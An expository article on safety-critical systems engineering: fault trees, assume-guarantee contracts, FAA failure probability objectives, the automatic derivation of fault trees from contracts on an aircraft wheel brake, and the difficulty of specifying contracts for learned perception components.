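# Contracts, fault trees and learned components in safety-critical systems

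## Fault trees, contracts and learned components

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Standard examples are aircraft brakes, reactor cooling and the software that steers an automated car. Before anyone relies on such a system, its engineers have to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. One technique for this is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous failure of the whole system to the component failures that could cause it. Another is contract-based design, in which engineers write down what each component may rely on and what it must deliver in return. Researchers have combined the two so that a computer can derive the fault tree from the contracts. Engineers developed both techniques for pumps, relays and conventional software. Many systems now also contain learned components, such as neural networks that interpret camera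 images, and it is not obvious that either technique works for them.

### Fault trees

A cooling system might have two pumps that share an electrical supply, and either pump alone can move enough water. The failure to be analysed is that no water flows, which is the top event of the fault tree. The analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause it, does the same for each cause, and stops at failures that need no further analysis, called basic events. In this example, the basic events are that pump 1 breaks ($P_1$), pump 2 breaks ($P_2$), and the power supply fails ($S$).

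Gates join the events. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Water stops only if pump 1 delivers nothing and pump 2 delivers nothing, so an AND gate sits at the top. Each pump delivers nothing if it breaks or loses power, so an OR gate sits below it on each side:

$$\text{no flow} = (P_1 \lor S) \land (P_2 \lor S) = S \lor (P_1 \land P_2)$$

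The left-hand form mentions the supply twice, although there is only one. The right-hand form lists the minimal cut sets, $\{S\}$ and $\{P_1, P_2\}$. A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a cut set. For example, $\{S, P_1\}$ is a cut set but not a minimal one, because $S$ alone causes the top event. So even without probabilities, the tree shows a weakness in the design, since the spare pump does not protect against a power failure.

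Now suppose that over a year each pump breaks with probability 0.01 and the supply fails with probability 0.001, all independently. For independent events, the probability of an AND is the product $\Pr(A)\Pr(B)$, and the probability of an OR is $\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B)$. Both pumps break with probability 0.0001, and the top event has probability

$$0.001 + 0.0001 - 0.001 \times 0.0001 = 0.0010999.$$

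Analysts often skip the subtraction and add up the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 0.0011. Jahanian (2025) shows in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* that this sum can never be too low. It can be much too high when failures are common. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of over 150 papers, gives the example of ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65.

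A more dangerous mistake is to work up the tree gate by gate, find that each pump delivers nothing with probability 0.01099, and multiply the two figures at the AND gate to get 0.00012. This is about nine times too low, because the multiplication treats the pumps' shared power supply as two independent ones. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn against this.

These numbers also help engineers decide where to spend money. Making the pumps ten times as reliable would lower the probability of losing the water by only 9 percent, whereas making the supply ten times as reliable would lower it to about 0.0002. One cause often contributes most of the probability. In Jahanian's worked example, a safety shutdown function has seven minimal cut sets, and the joint failure of two valves accounts for about 95 percent of the total.

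All of this assumes that components fail independently. Two identical pumps, however, may share a manufacturing defect. A single condition that makes two components fail together is called a common cause. If a defect that stops both pumps has probability 0.0005, the probability of the top event rises from about 0.0011 to 0.0016. The analyst can add the defect to the tree as another basic event, but has to think of it first. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that no algorithm can find common causes from the tree alone, since they lie outside it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) stresses that a tree contains only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, and that every event in it either happens or does not, with nothing in between.

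### Contracts and refinement

A fault tree describes how a system can fail, whereas a contract describes how a component should behave. We can model a component as a box with input ports, which its environment controls, and output ports, which the component controls. A trace records the values at all these ports over time. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of statements about traces, where $A$ is an assumption about the environment and $G$ is a guarantee that the component must meet when $A$ holds. For a pump, $A$ might be "the power is always on" and $G$ "whenever the controller demands water, water flows within five seconds".

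Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, make this exact. Let $M$ be the set of traces that an implementation can produce, and write $L(A)$ for the set of traces on which $A$ is true. The implementation satisfies the contract if

$$M \cap L(A) \subseteq L(G).$$

This means that the guarantee holds on every trace where the assumption holds. Where the assumption fails, the contract does not restrict the component's behaviour. If a pump's contract assumes a power supply, the pump does not break the contract by stopping during a power cut, and the fault lies with whatever should have supplied the power. The environment satisfies the contract if all its traces lie in $L(A)$.

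Contracts become useful when engineers split a system into parts. Give the cooling system a contract of its own: if the mains are on, water flows on demand. Give the power supply a contract (if the mains are on, the pumps have power) and each pump the contract above. The parts' contracts refine the system's contract if two things are true. Parts that each satisfy their own contract must together satisfy the system's. And each part must find its assumption met, given the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts. Writing $(A_i, G_i)$ for the contract of part $i$, and treating connected ports as the same variable, the conditions are

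$$A \land \bigwedge_i (A_i \to G_i) \;\Rightarrow\; G \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \land \bigwedge_{i \neq j} (A_i \to G_i) \;\Rightarrow\; A_j \ \text{ for every part } j.$$

People forget the second condition. If the pumps assume a voltage within 5 percent of nominal and the supply guarantees only 10 percent, the design is wrong, even though both may be good products. Engineers can find this error before building a pump, because the conditions involve only contracts. A company can therefore check an architecture early, give each contract to a different supplier, and later replace one supplier's part with another's without redoing the argument for the whole system.

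Ordinary contracts assume that every part works, so they don't account for failures. Pump 1's contract and the supply's are together enough to ensure that water flows, so pump 2 appears unnecessary. Bozzano and colleagues note the same about their main example, an aircraft wheel brake with a normal, an alternate and an emergency system. The normal system's contract suffices, and the other two systems matter only once something has failed. To represent failures, Bozzano and colleagues attach Boolean variables, here called failure ports, to each component. These record whether its guarantee or its assumption has failed.

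### Where the two ideas came from

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a Boeing guide for designers, gives the year as 1962. Ericson writes that Dave Haasl of Boeing saw the method's value in 1963 and that the company applied it to the entire missile from 1964. Boeing then adapted it to aircraft. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that NASA gave up numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, because an early estimate of the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back had come out so low. The nuclear industry took up such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its US regulator published the standard handbook on fault trees in 1981. Contracts come from the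 theory of programming. In 1969 Tony Hoare published a logic for proving programs correct, which pairs a condition that must hold before a piece of program runs with one that holds afterwards. Bertrand Meyer built such pairs into the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s and coined the name "design by contract". In the same decade Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, and separately Cliff Jones, worked out how to reason in this way about programs that run side by side, where each is part of the other's environment. System engineers needed that version because physical components, such as pumps and power supplies, also run side by side.

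### How civil aviation sets safety objectives

A fault tree yields a probability, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules for this. The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the scale of severity and allowed probability for large aircraft in the United States. The circular describes one acceptable way of meeting the FAA's safety rule for aircraft systems.

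| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | On the order of $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of $10^{-7}$ or less |
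| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of $10^{-9}$ or less |

Each figure is a fleet average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition will occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type by their total flying hours. The $10^{-3}$ for minor conditions is a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet it. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, derives the $10^{-9}$ from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Regulators attributed about a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, which gives $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. They divided that among a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, a number set by convention rather than counted, to get $10^{-9}$ for each.

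Engineers begin with a hazard assessment. They list the ways in which each function of the aircraft could fail and classify each failure by severity, which determines its safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of that failure. In the next stage, allocation, they use a proposed architecture and a fault tree to divide the objective among the components. Suppose that losing the cooling water were hazardous and that a flight lasts one hour. The limit of $10^{-7}$ has to cover both cut sets. The engineers might give half to the power supply, which may then fail with probability $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and half to the pair of pumps, each of which may then fail with probability of about $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The limit for each pump is much higher because the other pump provides backup. These figures become requirements on the suppliers. In the last stage, verification, the engineers use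 test results and real failure data to show that the finished system meets the objectives.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. It treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In a fault tree, this means that a catastrophic top event should have no minimal cut set with only one member. If losing the water were catastrophic, the two-pump design would not meet this requirement, even with a better power supply. The scale does not apply in the same way to design mistakes. Software bugs do not have an hourly failure rate like that of parts that wear out, and testing every state of a complex system is impossible. The FAA therefore accepts evidence of a disciplined development process instead (development assurance), and expects more rigour where the consequences are worse.

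### What changes with a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in front of a car. Programmers write the training procedure but not the rule the network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. The term covers the trained model and any processing around it, such as code that rescales camera images before they reach the model or discards implausible detections afterwards.

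Both the assumption and the guarantee of a contract are hard to write for this component. The obvious candidate for the assumption is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers design a system, such as daylight, dry city streets and speeds below 50 kilometres per hour. But these conditions describe the world, while the network's input is pixels, and deciding whether an array of pixels shows a dry street in daylight is itself a perception problem. The guarantee is even harder to write. "Report every pedestrian in view" is clear to a human reader, but no one can write it as a formula over pixel values. If engineers could, they would have little need to train a network. They use training examples in place of the formula, and these cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

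Engineers rarely have a complete specification of what a learned component should do with every input. A network trained to reproduce a large lookup table is an exception, because the table is its specification. Partial requirements are also often easy to state, such as keeping a steering command within limits. But perception components usually lack a complete specification, which makes the usual terms of safety engineering harder to apply. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". A seized pump fits that definition, but a network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume may be running exactly as it did when it passed its tests, with nothing broken. Standards for road vehicles call this a functional insufficiency.

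Designers often respond by adding a monitor, a component that checks another component's output and signals when it should not be trusted, or by putting a human supervisor in charge. Either helps only if the monitoring works. Boeing's early guide already describes this pattern, in which the undesired event occurs when a component fails and its safety monitor has failed too. It is easy to draw an AND gate by hand for one such pair. It is less clear whether a tree that a computer derives from contracts will trace a monitor that fails to signal, or an inattentive supervisor, to the right hazard. The FAA also does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

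That is the first of two open questions. The second is whether learned components can meet contracts at all, and if so, what kind. The answer affects the first question because a leaf of such a tree represents the failure of a component's guarantee. Without a guarantee, the leaf has no definite meaning and no measurable probability.

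## How a fault tree is derived from component contracts

Before 2014, programs could already generate fault trees, but engineers first had to model how every component behaves and list the ways it could break. The trees were also flat, each with a single OR gate over a list of minimal cut sets. A flat tree doesn't show how a failure spreads from one subsystem to the next, and it can take hours to compute for a large system. In 2014 Bozzano and colleagues published a method that starts from an architecture whose contracts the engineers have already written and checked, and needs neither the behavioural models nor the list of faults. The events in the tree are failures to meet these contracts, and the tree has the same levels as the architecture.

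### Failure ports and extended contracts

The method gives every component $S$ two failure ports. The port $f^O_S$ is true if the component fails to deliver its guarantee, and $f^I_S$ is true if the environment fails to meet the component's assumption. The superscripts stand for output and input, since the component is responsible for the guarantee and the environment for the assumption. A component with several contracts has a pair of ports for each.

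These ports weaken the contract. In place of $A_S$ and $G_S$, the extended contract has

$$A^X_S = (\neg f^I_S \to A_S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G^X_S = (\neg f^O_S \to G_S),$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\to$ means "if … then". The second formula requires the guarantee to hold if the component has not failed. If it has failed, the formula is true whatever the component does. The first formula treats the environment in the same way.

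A failed pump may therefore stop, run at half speed or even work normally, so the engineers need no list of faults. Any fault that violates the guarantee makes the same port true, whether it is a seized bearing, a burnt-out motor, a software bug or something nobody has thought of. A functional insufficiency has the same effect. If a neural network's contract guaranteed that it would report every pedestrian, a missed pedestrian would make its port true.

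### From contracts to gates

An ordinary refinement check determines whether the parts' contracts together ensure the parent's guarantee. When the contracts include failure ports, the check instead identifies which failures would allow a violation of that guarantee.

Take the cooling system again, with its power supply and two pumps. A model checker is a program that determines whether any trace satisfies a given set of conditions. Here it looks for a trace on which the controller demands water and none flows. Suppose it allows only pump 1 to fail. Then the mains are on, the supply delivers power, and pump 2 must deliver water, so there is no such trace. If both pumps may fail, there is one. There is also one if only the supply may fail, because both pumps then lose their power and their contracts no longer oblige them to do anything. The same happens if the mains fail, which violates the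 assumption of the whole system. The minimal combinations give

$$f^O_{\text{cooling}} = f^I_{\text{cooling}} \lor f^O_{\text{supply}} \lor (f^O_{\text{pump 1}} \land f^O_{\text{pump 2}}).$$

This is the tree that we drew by hand, plus the failure of the mains, which we had left out.

In general, let $U$ range over the subcomponents of $S$. The method computes

$$f^O_S := \mathrm{MCS}\Big(\bigwedge_U (A^X_U \to G^X_U) \land A^X_S,\;\; \neg G_S,\;\; \{f^I_S\} \cup \{f^O_U\}_U\Big).$$

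The first argument describes what can happen, namely every trace on which the subcomponents satisfy their extended contracts and the environment of $S$ satisfies its extended assumption. The second is the event to explain, a violation of the guarantee of $S$. The third lists the failures that may appear in the answer. $\mathrm{MCS}$ returns the minimal cut sets as a formula, with an AND between the members of each set and an OR between the sets. That formula is the gate below $f^O_S$. (The formulas here leave out the wiring, as before, by treating connected ports as the same variable.)

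A similar formula shows which failures can violate the assumption of a subcomponent $V$. The event is $\neg A_V$, and the calculation leaves out $V$'s own contract and failure port. For pump 1 the result is $f^I_{\text{pump 1}} = f^I_{\text{cooling}} \lor f^O_{\text{supply}}$, which means that the pump lacks power if the mains or the supply fails.

The model checker searches for failures that make a violation possible, even if they don't make it certain. For example, two failed pumps might still deliver water, but no contract guarantees that they will. A cut set in this method is therefore a set of failures after which the contracts no longer rule out a violation.

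### The wheel brake

Bozzano and colleagues demonstrate the method on an airliner's wheel brake. The example comes from ARP4761, an aircraft safety assessment guideline from the engineering society SAE, which also contains a hand-made fault tree. Three systems can brake the wheels. The normal system takes its hydraulic pressure from a "green" supply and its commands from an electronic control unit. The alternate system uses a separate "blue" supply and takes over automatically when the normal system fails. The emergency system takes over when both have failed.

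The contracts use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its two main operators are $\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{F}$, where $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment, and $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment. (The bold $\mathbf{G}$ is unrelated to the $G$ for guarantee.) $P_1$ and $P_2$ are separate signals that the pilot is pressing the brake pedals. $GP$ and $BP$ mean that the green and blue supplies are working, and $SP$ means that the control unit has electrical power. $B_N$, $B_A$ and $B_E$ mean that the normal, alternate and emergency systems are braking, and $B$ means that at least one of them is. The symbol $\top$ is a condition that is always true.

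| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brake system (wbs) | $\mathbf{G}((P_1 = P_2) \land GP \land BP \land SP)$ | $\mathbf{G}((P_1 \lor P_2) \to \mathbf{F}\,B)$ |
| Normal system (nwbs) | $\mathbf{G}((P_1 = P_2) \land SP \land GP)$ | $\mathbf{G}((P_1 \lor P_2) \to \mathbf{F}\,B_N)$ |
| Alternate system (awbs) | $\mathbf{G}(BP)$ | $\mathbf{G}(((P_1 \lor P_2) \land \neg\mathbf{F}\,B_N) \to \mathbf{F}\,B_A)$ |
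| Emergency system (ewbs) | $\top$ | $\mathbf{G}(((P_1 \lor P_2) \land \neg\mathbf{F}\,B_N \land \neg\mathbf{F}\,B_A) \to \mathbf{F}\,B_E)$ |

The whole system assumes that the two pedal signals always agree and that all three power sources always work. It guarantees that whenever the pilot presses the pedals, the brakes will eventually come on. The normal system guarantees the same for its own brakes and does not need the blue supply. The alternate system assumes only that the blue supply works, and guarantees braking if the pilot presses the pedals and the normal brakes never respond. The emergency system assumes nothing and guarantees braking if neither of the other two ever brakes.

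"Eventually" is a weak guarantee, since a brake that came on a minute late would satisfy it. This is a simplification in the example. The method can also handle time limits, because OCRA, the software in which the group implemented it, accepts logics that express them.

To find the gate for $f^O_{\text{wbs}}$, the model checker searches for a trace on which the pilot presses the pedals and no brake ever comes on. The gate's inputs may include four ports, which are the failures of the three braking systems and $f^I_{\text{wbs}}$, the failure of the whole system's assumption. Of the sixteen combinations of these failures, the following seven are enough to determine the gate.

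| Failures allowed | Can all braking be lost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and alternate | No | The emergency system brakes |
| Normal and emergency | No | The alternate system brakes |
| Alternate and emergency | No | The normal system brakes |
| Assumption | No | The emergency system needs no power |
| Assumption, normal and alternate | No | The emergency system still brakes |
| Assumption and emergency | Yes | Without power, neither of the other systems has to brake |
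| Normal, alternate and emergency | Yes | No system has to brake |

The two combinations with "yes" are minimal, and every other combination that can cause a loss of braking contains one of them. The gate is therefore

$$f^O_{\text{wbs}} = (f^O_{\text{awbs}} \land f^O_{\text{nwbs}} \land f^O_{\text{ewbs}}) \lor (f^I_{\text{wbs}} \land f^O_{\text{ewbs}}).$$

The aircraft can lose all wheel braking if all three braking systems fail, or if the power sources and the emergency system fail. The emergency system appears in both of these cut sets because it is the only one whose contract has no assumptions. The alternate and emergency systems looked unnecessary in the original contracts, but the cut sets show that they serve as backups.

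The method also gives $f^I_{\text{nwbs}} = f^I_{\text{wbs}}$ and $f^I_{\text{awbs}} = f^I_{\text{wbs}}$. The assumptions of the normal and alternate systems are violated only if the assumption of the whole brake system is violated. The model checker finds no combination that violates the emergency system's assumption, because that assumption is always true.

### Building the rest of the tree

The program repeats this calculation at every level of the architecture. It starts with the failure of a contract near the top, computes its gate, and then computes a gate for each subcomponent failure in the result. It stops at components that the engineers have not divided further. The failures of those components and of the whole system's environment are the basic events. The program replaces each failed assumption at the levels in between with its formula, so these assumptions have no boxes of their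 own in the tree. For example, $f^I_{\text{nwbs}}$ becomes $f^I_{\text{wbs}}$ wherever it appears.

If the engineers later divide a basic component into parts, its basic event becomes an intermediate event with a gate below it, and the rest of the tree stays the same. The engineers can therefore start the safety analysis with a rough architecture and refine both together.

In the full example, the top event is a loss of all wheel braking without a warning to the crew. It occurs only if the brake system and the component that announces braking failures both fail. The branch for the failure of the normal system runs through its hydraulic parts and electronic control unit down to the unit's two redundant channels and the switch between them. Bozzano and colleagues found that the generated tree's events correspond almost one to one with those of the handmade tree, but only after they split each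 redundant channel's contract in two. One contract covers commanding the brakes, and the other covers reporting, through a validity monitor, that the channel has failed to do so. The generated tree has more detail about monitoring, and it includes a failure of the environment wherever a component depends on the environment.

### Why the tree misses no cut set

Two theorems describe how far an engineer can trust such a tree. The first is that if the parts' original contracts refine the parent's contract, their extended contracts refine the parent's extended contract, provided the failure ports are connected as above. Engineers therefore don't have to check the refinement again after adding failures.

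Suppose the parts and the environment satisfy their extended contracts on some trace, but the parent's guarantee does not hold. Then the failures on that trace form a cut set. The formula $f^O_S$ covers every cut set, so it is true on that trace. So whenever $f^O_S$ is false, the guarantee holds, as the parent's extended contract requires. The same argument works for the assumptions. The original refinement needs to be correct because otherwise the parent's guarantee could be violated with no failure present.

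According to the second theorem, every cut set of a flat analysis is also a cut set of the flattened tree. Flattening the tree means replacing each intermediate event with its formula until only basic events remain. The flat analysis ignores the intermediate contracts and uses the extended guarantees of the lowest components and the extended assumption of the whole system to find failures that allow a violation of the top guarantee. The theorem follows from applying the first theorem level by level. If the lowest components satisfy their extended contracts, then so do the components above them, and so on up to the top. The top failure port must therefore be true whenever the top guarantee is violated.

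The flattened tree can contain cut sets that the flat analysis rules out, and a set that is minimal within one gate may not be minimal in the whole tree. The tree may therefore overstate the danger of a design, but not understate it, provided that the contracts are correct.

### Where the false cut sets come from

False cut sets arise because each contract indicates only that a failure has happened and omits the lower-level details that would rule out some combinations of failures.

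The brake system's assumption is a good place to see this. Suppose the engineers add the green and blue supplies to the architecture as components next to the brake system, with failures $g$ and $b$. The brake system assumes that both work, so losing either one violates its assumption, and $f^I_{\text{wbs}} = g \lor b$. Write $N$, $A$ and $E$ for the failures of the normal, alternate and emergency systems. Substituting into the gate gives

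$$f^O_{\text{wbs}} = (N \land A \land E) \lor ((g \lor b) \land E).$$

One cut set is $\{g, E\}$. But if only the green supply and the emergency system fail, the alternate system still brakes on the blue supply. An analysis that keeps track of which supply feeds which system gives

$$E \land (N \lor g) \land (A \lor b),$$

where all braking stops only if each of the three systems has failed or lost its power. The difference can be large. If all five failures are independent and each has probability $10^{-4}$ per flight hour, the tree gives about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and the second formula about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. The first figure misses the FAA's limit of $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic failure, whereas the second meets it easily. The engineers could avoid the error here by placing the supplies inside the brake system, next to the three systems that use them.

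Guarantees can cause the same problem. Suppose that two pumps deliver 50 litres per second each, that the contract for the pair guarantees 100, and that the reactor needs only 40. If one pump fails, the other still delivers more than the reactor needs, but the pair breaks its contract. The fault tree is then built as if the pair might deliver no water at all, so each pump appears as a single point of failure. A manufacturer who relied on the tree might add an unnecessary third pump.

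The remedy is to lower the pair's contract to 40 litres, so that the pair fails only when both pumps fail. *Tightening a Contract Refinement*, by Cimatti, Demasi and Tonetta, presents a technique for finding contracts that demand more than the refinement needs. A program attaches Boolean switches to parts of each formula, such as one of several conditions joined by AND, and searches for settings that weaken the contracts while keeping the refinement correct. It can drop an unnecessary condition or replace "greater than" with "at least". These kinds of change would not lower 100 to 40, though Cimatti and colleagues leave room for adding others. They intend the technique to help designers, not to improve fault trees, but it is relevant to false cut sets caused by unnecessarily strong contracts. False cut sets can still occur when all the contracts are necessary, as in the example with the two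 supplies.

Bozzano and colleagues also tested how much precision the contract-based tree loses in their brake example. They gave each of the lowest-level components a concrete behavioural model and compared the tree with a flat analysis of those models. When the modelled components needed power to work, both methods found the same minimal cut sets. When the components kept working without power, the flat analysis found a tighter collection of cut sets because it could use that fact. The contracts allow a component without power to do anything, so the tree has to cover the worst case. This is one comparison on one small system, and there is no general bound on the error. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues confirmed on a larger brake that the trees are pessimistic and said that measuring how pessimistic they are is an open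 problem.

In that larger study, Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Boeing (2015) write that the conventional method gives precise results but requires engineers to define the failure modes, such as a valve that sticks closed. The contract method needs only the architecture and its contracts, but its results are approximate. It is still useful early in the design, before engineers have chosen the aircraft's valves.

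### How the method scales

The 2014 paper also compares the speed of the two methods on variants of the brake whose lowest components have behavioural models. The variants have from 9 to 29 possible faults, and the researchers ran each method with two solver settings. The first setting used only binary decision diagrams, which store and manipulate Boolean functions compactly. The second used bounded model checking to search traces of up to 20 steps for cut sets, then used decision diagrams to find the rest. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

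| Faults | Minimal cut sets | Contract method, diagrams only | Flat method, diagrams only | Contract method, combined | Flat method, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 701 | 619 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 701 | 1,106 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 22 | 701 | 3,180 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 42 | 702 | Timed out | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 13 | 50 | 702 | Timed out | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 29 | 3,316 | 703 | Timed out | 1.8 | 582 |

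With 9 faults and diagrams only, the flat method was slightly faster than the contract method. With 12 faults, it did not finish within the hour, while the contract method took one second longer than it had with 9. The combined setting helped both methods, but the flat method still slowed down as the number of faults grew, and with 29 faults it took over 300 times as long as the contract method.

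The extra faults hardly slow the contract method because they affect only the lowest components, whose analysis always took less than a second. Nearly all the time goes to the contracts, which stay the same. The flat method has to enumerate every minimal cut set of the whole system, and the number of these sets rose from 6 to 3,316. Much of the time saved comes from using a hierarchical tree, which represents fault combinations without listing them. An engineer who wants the full list still has to expand the tree.

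A second test kept the number of faults at 9 and varied the number of steps that the system waits before it starts an emergency reaction. With diagrams only, the contract method took 11 minutes 40 seconds at both 10 and 15 steps, while the flat method's time rose from 14 minutes to over 50 minutes. With the combined setting, the contract method took 2 seconds at both 10 and 15 steps, while the flat method's time rose from 7 seconds to 15 seconds. The contract method also saves work when a supplier changes a part, because the program only has to repeat the analysis of that part, whereas the flat method has to start again.

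These tests suit the contract method because they add faults inside the components without changing the contracts. A system with more levels or more complicated contracts would take longer to analyze. The times also exclude the work of writing the contracts. Cimatti and colleagues describe this as a burden on the designer, who must work out which contracts are necessary and how to simplify them without breaking the refinement.

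### Limits and later extensions

Bozzano and colleagues name three limits of the method: it does not account for when failures happen, it cannot handle circular dependencies, and it gives no probabilities. Their group has since worked on all three, but mostly with other kinds of models.

The method reads each failure port once, at the start of a trace, so a component either satisfies its contract for the whole trace or guarantees nothing. This still covers failures that begin late, because a component that guarantees nothing may work for an hour and then stop. But the order of failures can matter. For example, the backup never starts if the switch to it jams before the main system fails, but a jam after the backup has taken over does no harm. The tree cannot distinguish these cases, so the analysis has to assume the worse one. The 2014 paper proposes more detailed failure patterns as future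 work.

The group modeled timing in other work. *Safety Assessment in COMPASS* (Bozzano, 2015) describes software from European Space Agency projects that can take the order of basic events into account. The software displays the order with a "priority AND" gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a given sequence. Bozzano's *SMT-Based Validation of Timed Failure Propagation Graphs* applies automated reasoning to graphs of how failures spread over time, which engineers use for diagnosis. Neither work adds timing to the failure ports of contracts.

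Circular dependencies are common in machines. A generator may need cooling water from a pump that needs electricity from the generator. Once the engineers divide both into parts, each machine's failure appears in the formula for the other's, so replacing each event with its formula never ends. A second problem is that the formulas allow each machine to have failed only because the other did, without any original fault. Bozzano and colleagues assume that there are no such loops, and note that analysts can often break them by introducing time delays.

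Two later papers by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues deal with loops in models that directly describe how faults spread between components. *Efficient Analysis of Cyclic Redundancy Architectures via Boolean Fault Propagation* (2022) analyses systems with redundant components that depend on one another in a circle, which had previously required computationally demanding step-by-step reasoning. *Analysis of Cyclic Fault Propagation via ASP* (2022) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a statement cannot justify itself. This rules out failures that cause each other without any initial fault. One of the paper's two encodings was much faster than the group's earlier approach, but the other did not bring the expected improvement. These techniques might carry over to contracts, since the gates are also Boolean formulas over failures, but the papers deal with propagation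 models.

The third limit is that the 2014 method gives only the structure of the tree, while safety objectives require a probability. The paper leaves numerical evaluation to future work. An engineer could assign a probability to each basic event and calculate the probability of the top event as usual, but the false cut sets would inflate the result by an unknown amount. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues compute both the minimal cut sets and the probability of the top event for behavioural models in *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis*. "Anytime" means that the program can stop early with a usable answer. According to Bozzano's COMPASS presentation, the plan is to find the smallest cut sets first and give lower and upper bounds on the probability after finding those of each size. The larger brake study also calculated its probabilities from flat trees.

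The contract method is also used for other kinds of requirements, such as security. *Contract-Based Verification of MILS-AADL Models* (Tonetta, 2015) describes how the group added the method to the COMPASS software and applied it to an example called Starlight. In this example, a user switches a device between a high-security and a low-security side, and secret data must never leave through the low side. The contract assumes that the user switches to the high side before entering secret data. A further requirement is that no single failure may lead to a leak, and the group generated a fault tree to examine this. Under the method, a user forgetting to switch counts as a failure of the environment.

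The tree also cannot include a failure that violates no contract. This limit follows from the definition of the failure ports, so a faster solver would not remove it. The brake contracts require braking when the pilot presses the pedals but do not forbid it at other times. A brake that locked the wheels during take-off would satisfy every guarantee in the table, so all the failure ports could stay false. To cover this hazard, the engineers have to think of it and add another contract, such as one guaranteeing that the brakes come on only when the pilot presses the pedals. The program can then derive a second tree for the new guarantee.

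The derived tree can also miss common causes, as handmade trees can. If a bursting tyre could cut both the green and the blue hydraulic lines, the tree would still show the failures of the normal and alternate systems as two separate events unless the architecture contained something that connects them. The second theorem does not rule this out, because the flat analysis starts from the same contracts and has the same gap.

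## Other ways to compose component failures, and a trial on an aircraft brake system

An older way to derive a fault tree uses no contracts. Engineers describe how each component fails and how it passes on its neighbours' failures, and a program combines these descriptions. A newer approach keeps the contracts but adds a list of faults.

### Failure logic written by hand

A component fault tree is a small fault tree for one component. Besides gates and basic events, it has input failure modes, for failures that arrive from other components, and output failure modes, for failures that the component passes on. Engineers attach each failure mode to a port. When they connect two components, the output failure modes of the first feed the input failure modes of the second. *ALFRED* (Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann, 2021) explains that removing the input and output failure modes leaves an ordinary fault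 tree. Its example is a radio-controlled car that brakes for obstacles. The tree for the car's ultrasonic sensor has two basic events: a false negative, which leads to an undetected obstacle, and a false positive, which leads to braking when there is no obstacle.

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), a method from the University of Hull, works on the same principle, but engineers write logical expressions instead of drawing trees. Each expression gives the causes of one deviation at an output port, such as an omission (missing output) or a commission (output when there should be none). The program starts from a deviation of the whole system and follows the connections backwards. It replaces each deviation at an input with the expression for the output that feeds it, until only faults inside components remain.

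Sharvia (2011), in *Integrated Application of Compositional and Behavioural Safety Analysis*, applied HiP-HOPS to a simplified aircraft wheel brake with a green and a blue hydraulic line. Let $V$ be a failure of the selector valve, which chooses between the lines, and $C$ a failure of the control unit's braking commands. Let $G_1, G_2, G_3$ be failures of the green line's pump, supply valve and meter valve, and $B_1, B_2, B_3$ the same for the blue line. The results amount to

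$$\text{no braking} = V \lor C \lor \big((G_1 \lor G_2 \lor G_3) \land (B_1 \lor B_2 \lor B_3)\big),$$

which has two single points of failure and nine pairs. Sharvia had left out the usual emergency system to see whether the analysis would reveal the need for it. She then added a reserve of pressurised fluid and a valve that responds directly to the pedal, and a second run found no single point of failure.

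Sharvia used a model checker to test whether the blue line supplies pressure whenever the green line does not and nothing in the blue line has failed. The checker found a counterexample in which the blue line was healthy but supplied no pressure because it was on standby. The failure expressions described only failures, so they could not distinguish an output that was missing because of a failure from one that had not been requested. Sharvia had to add the activation signal by hand.

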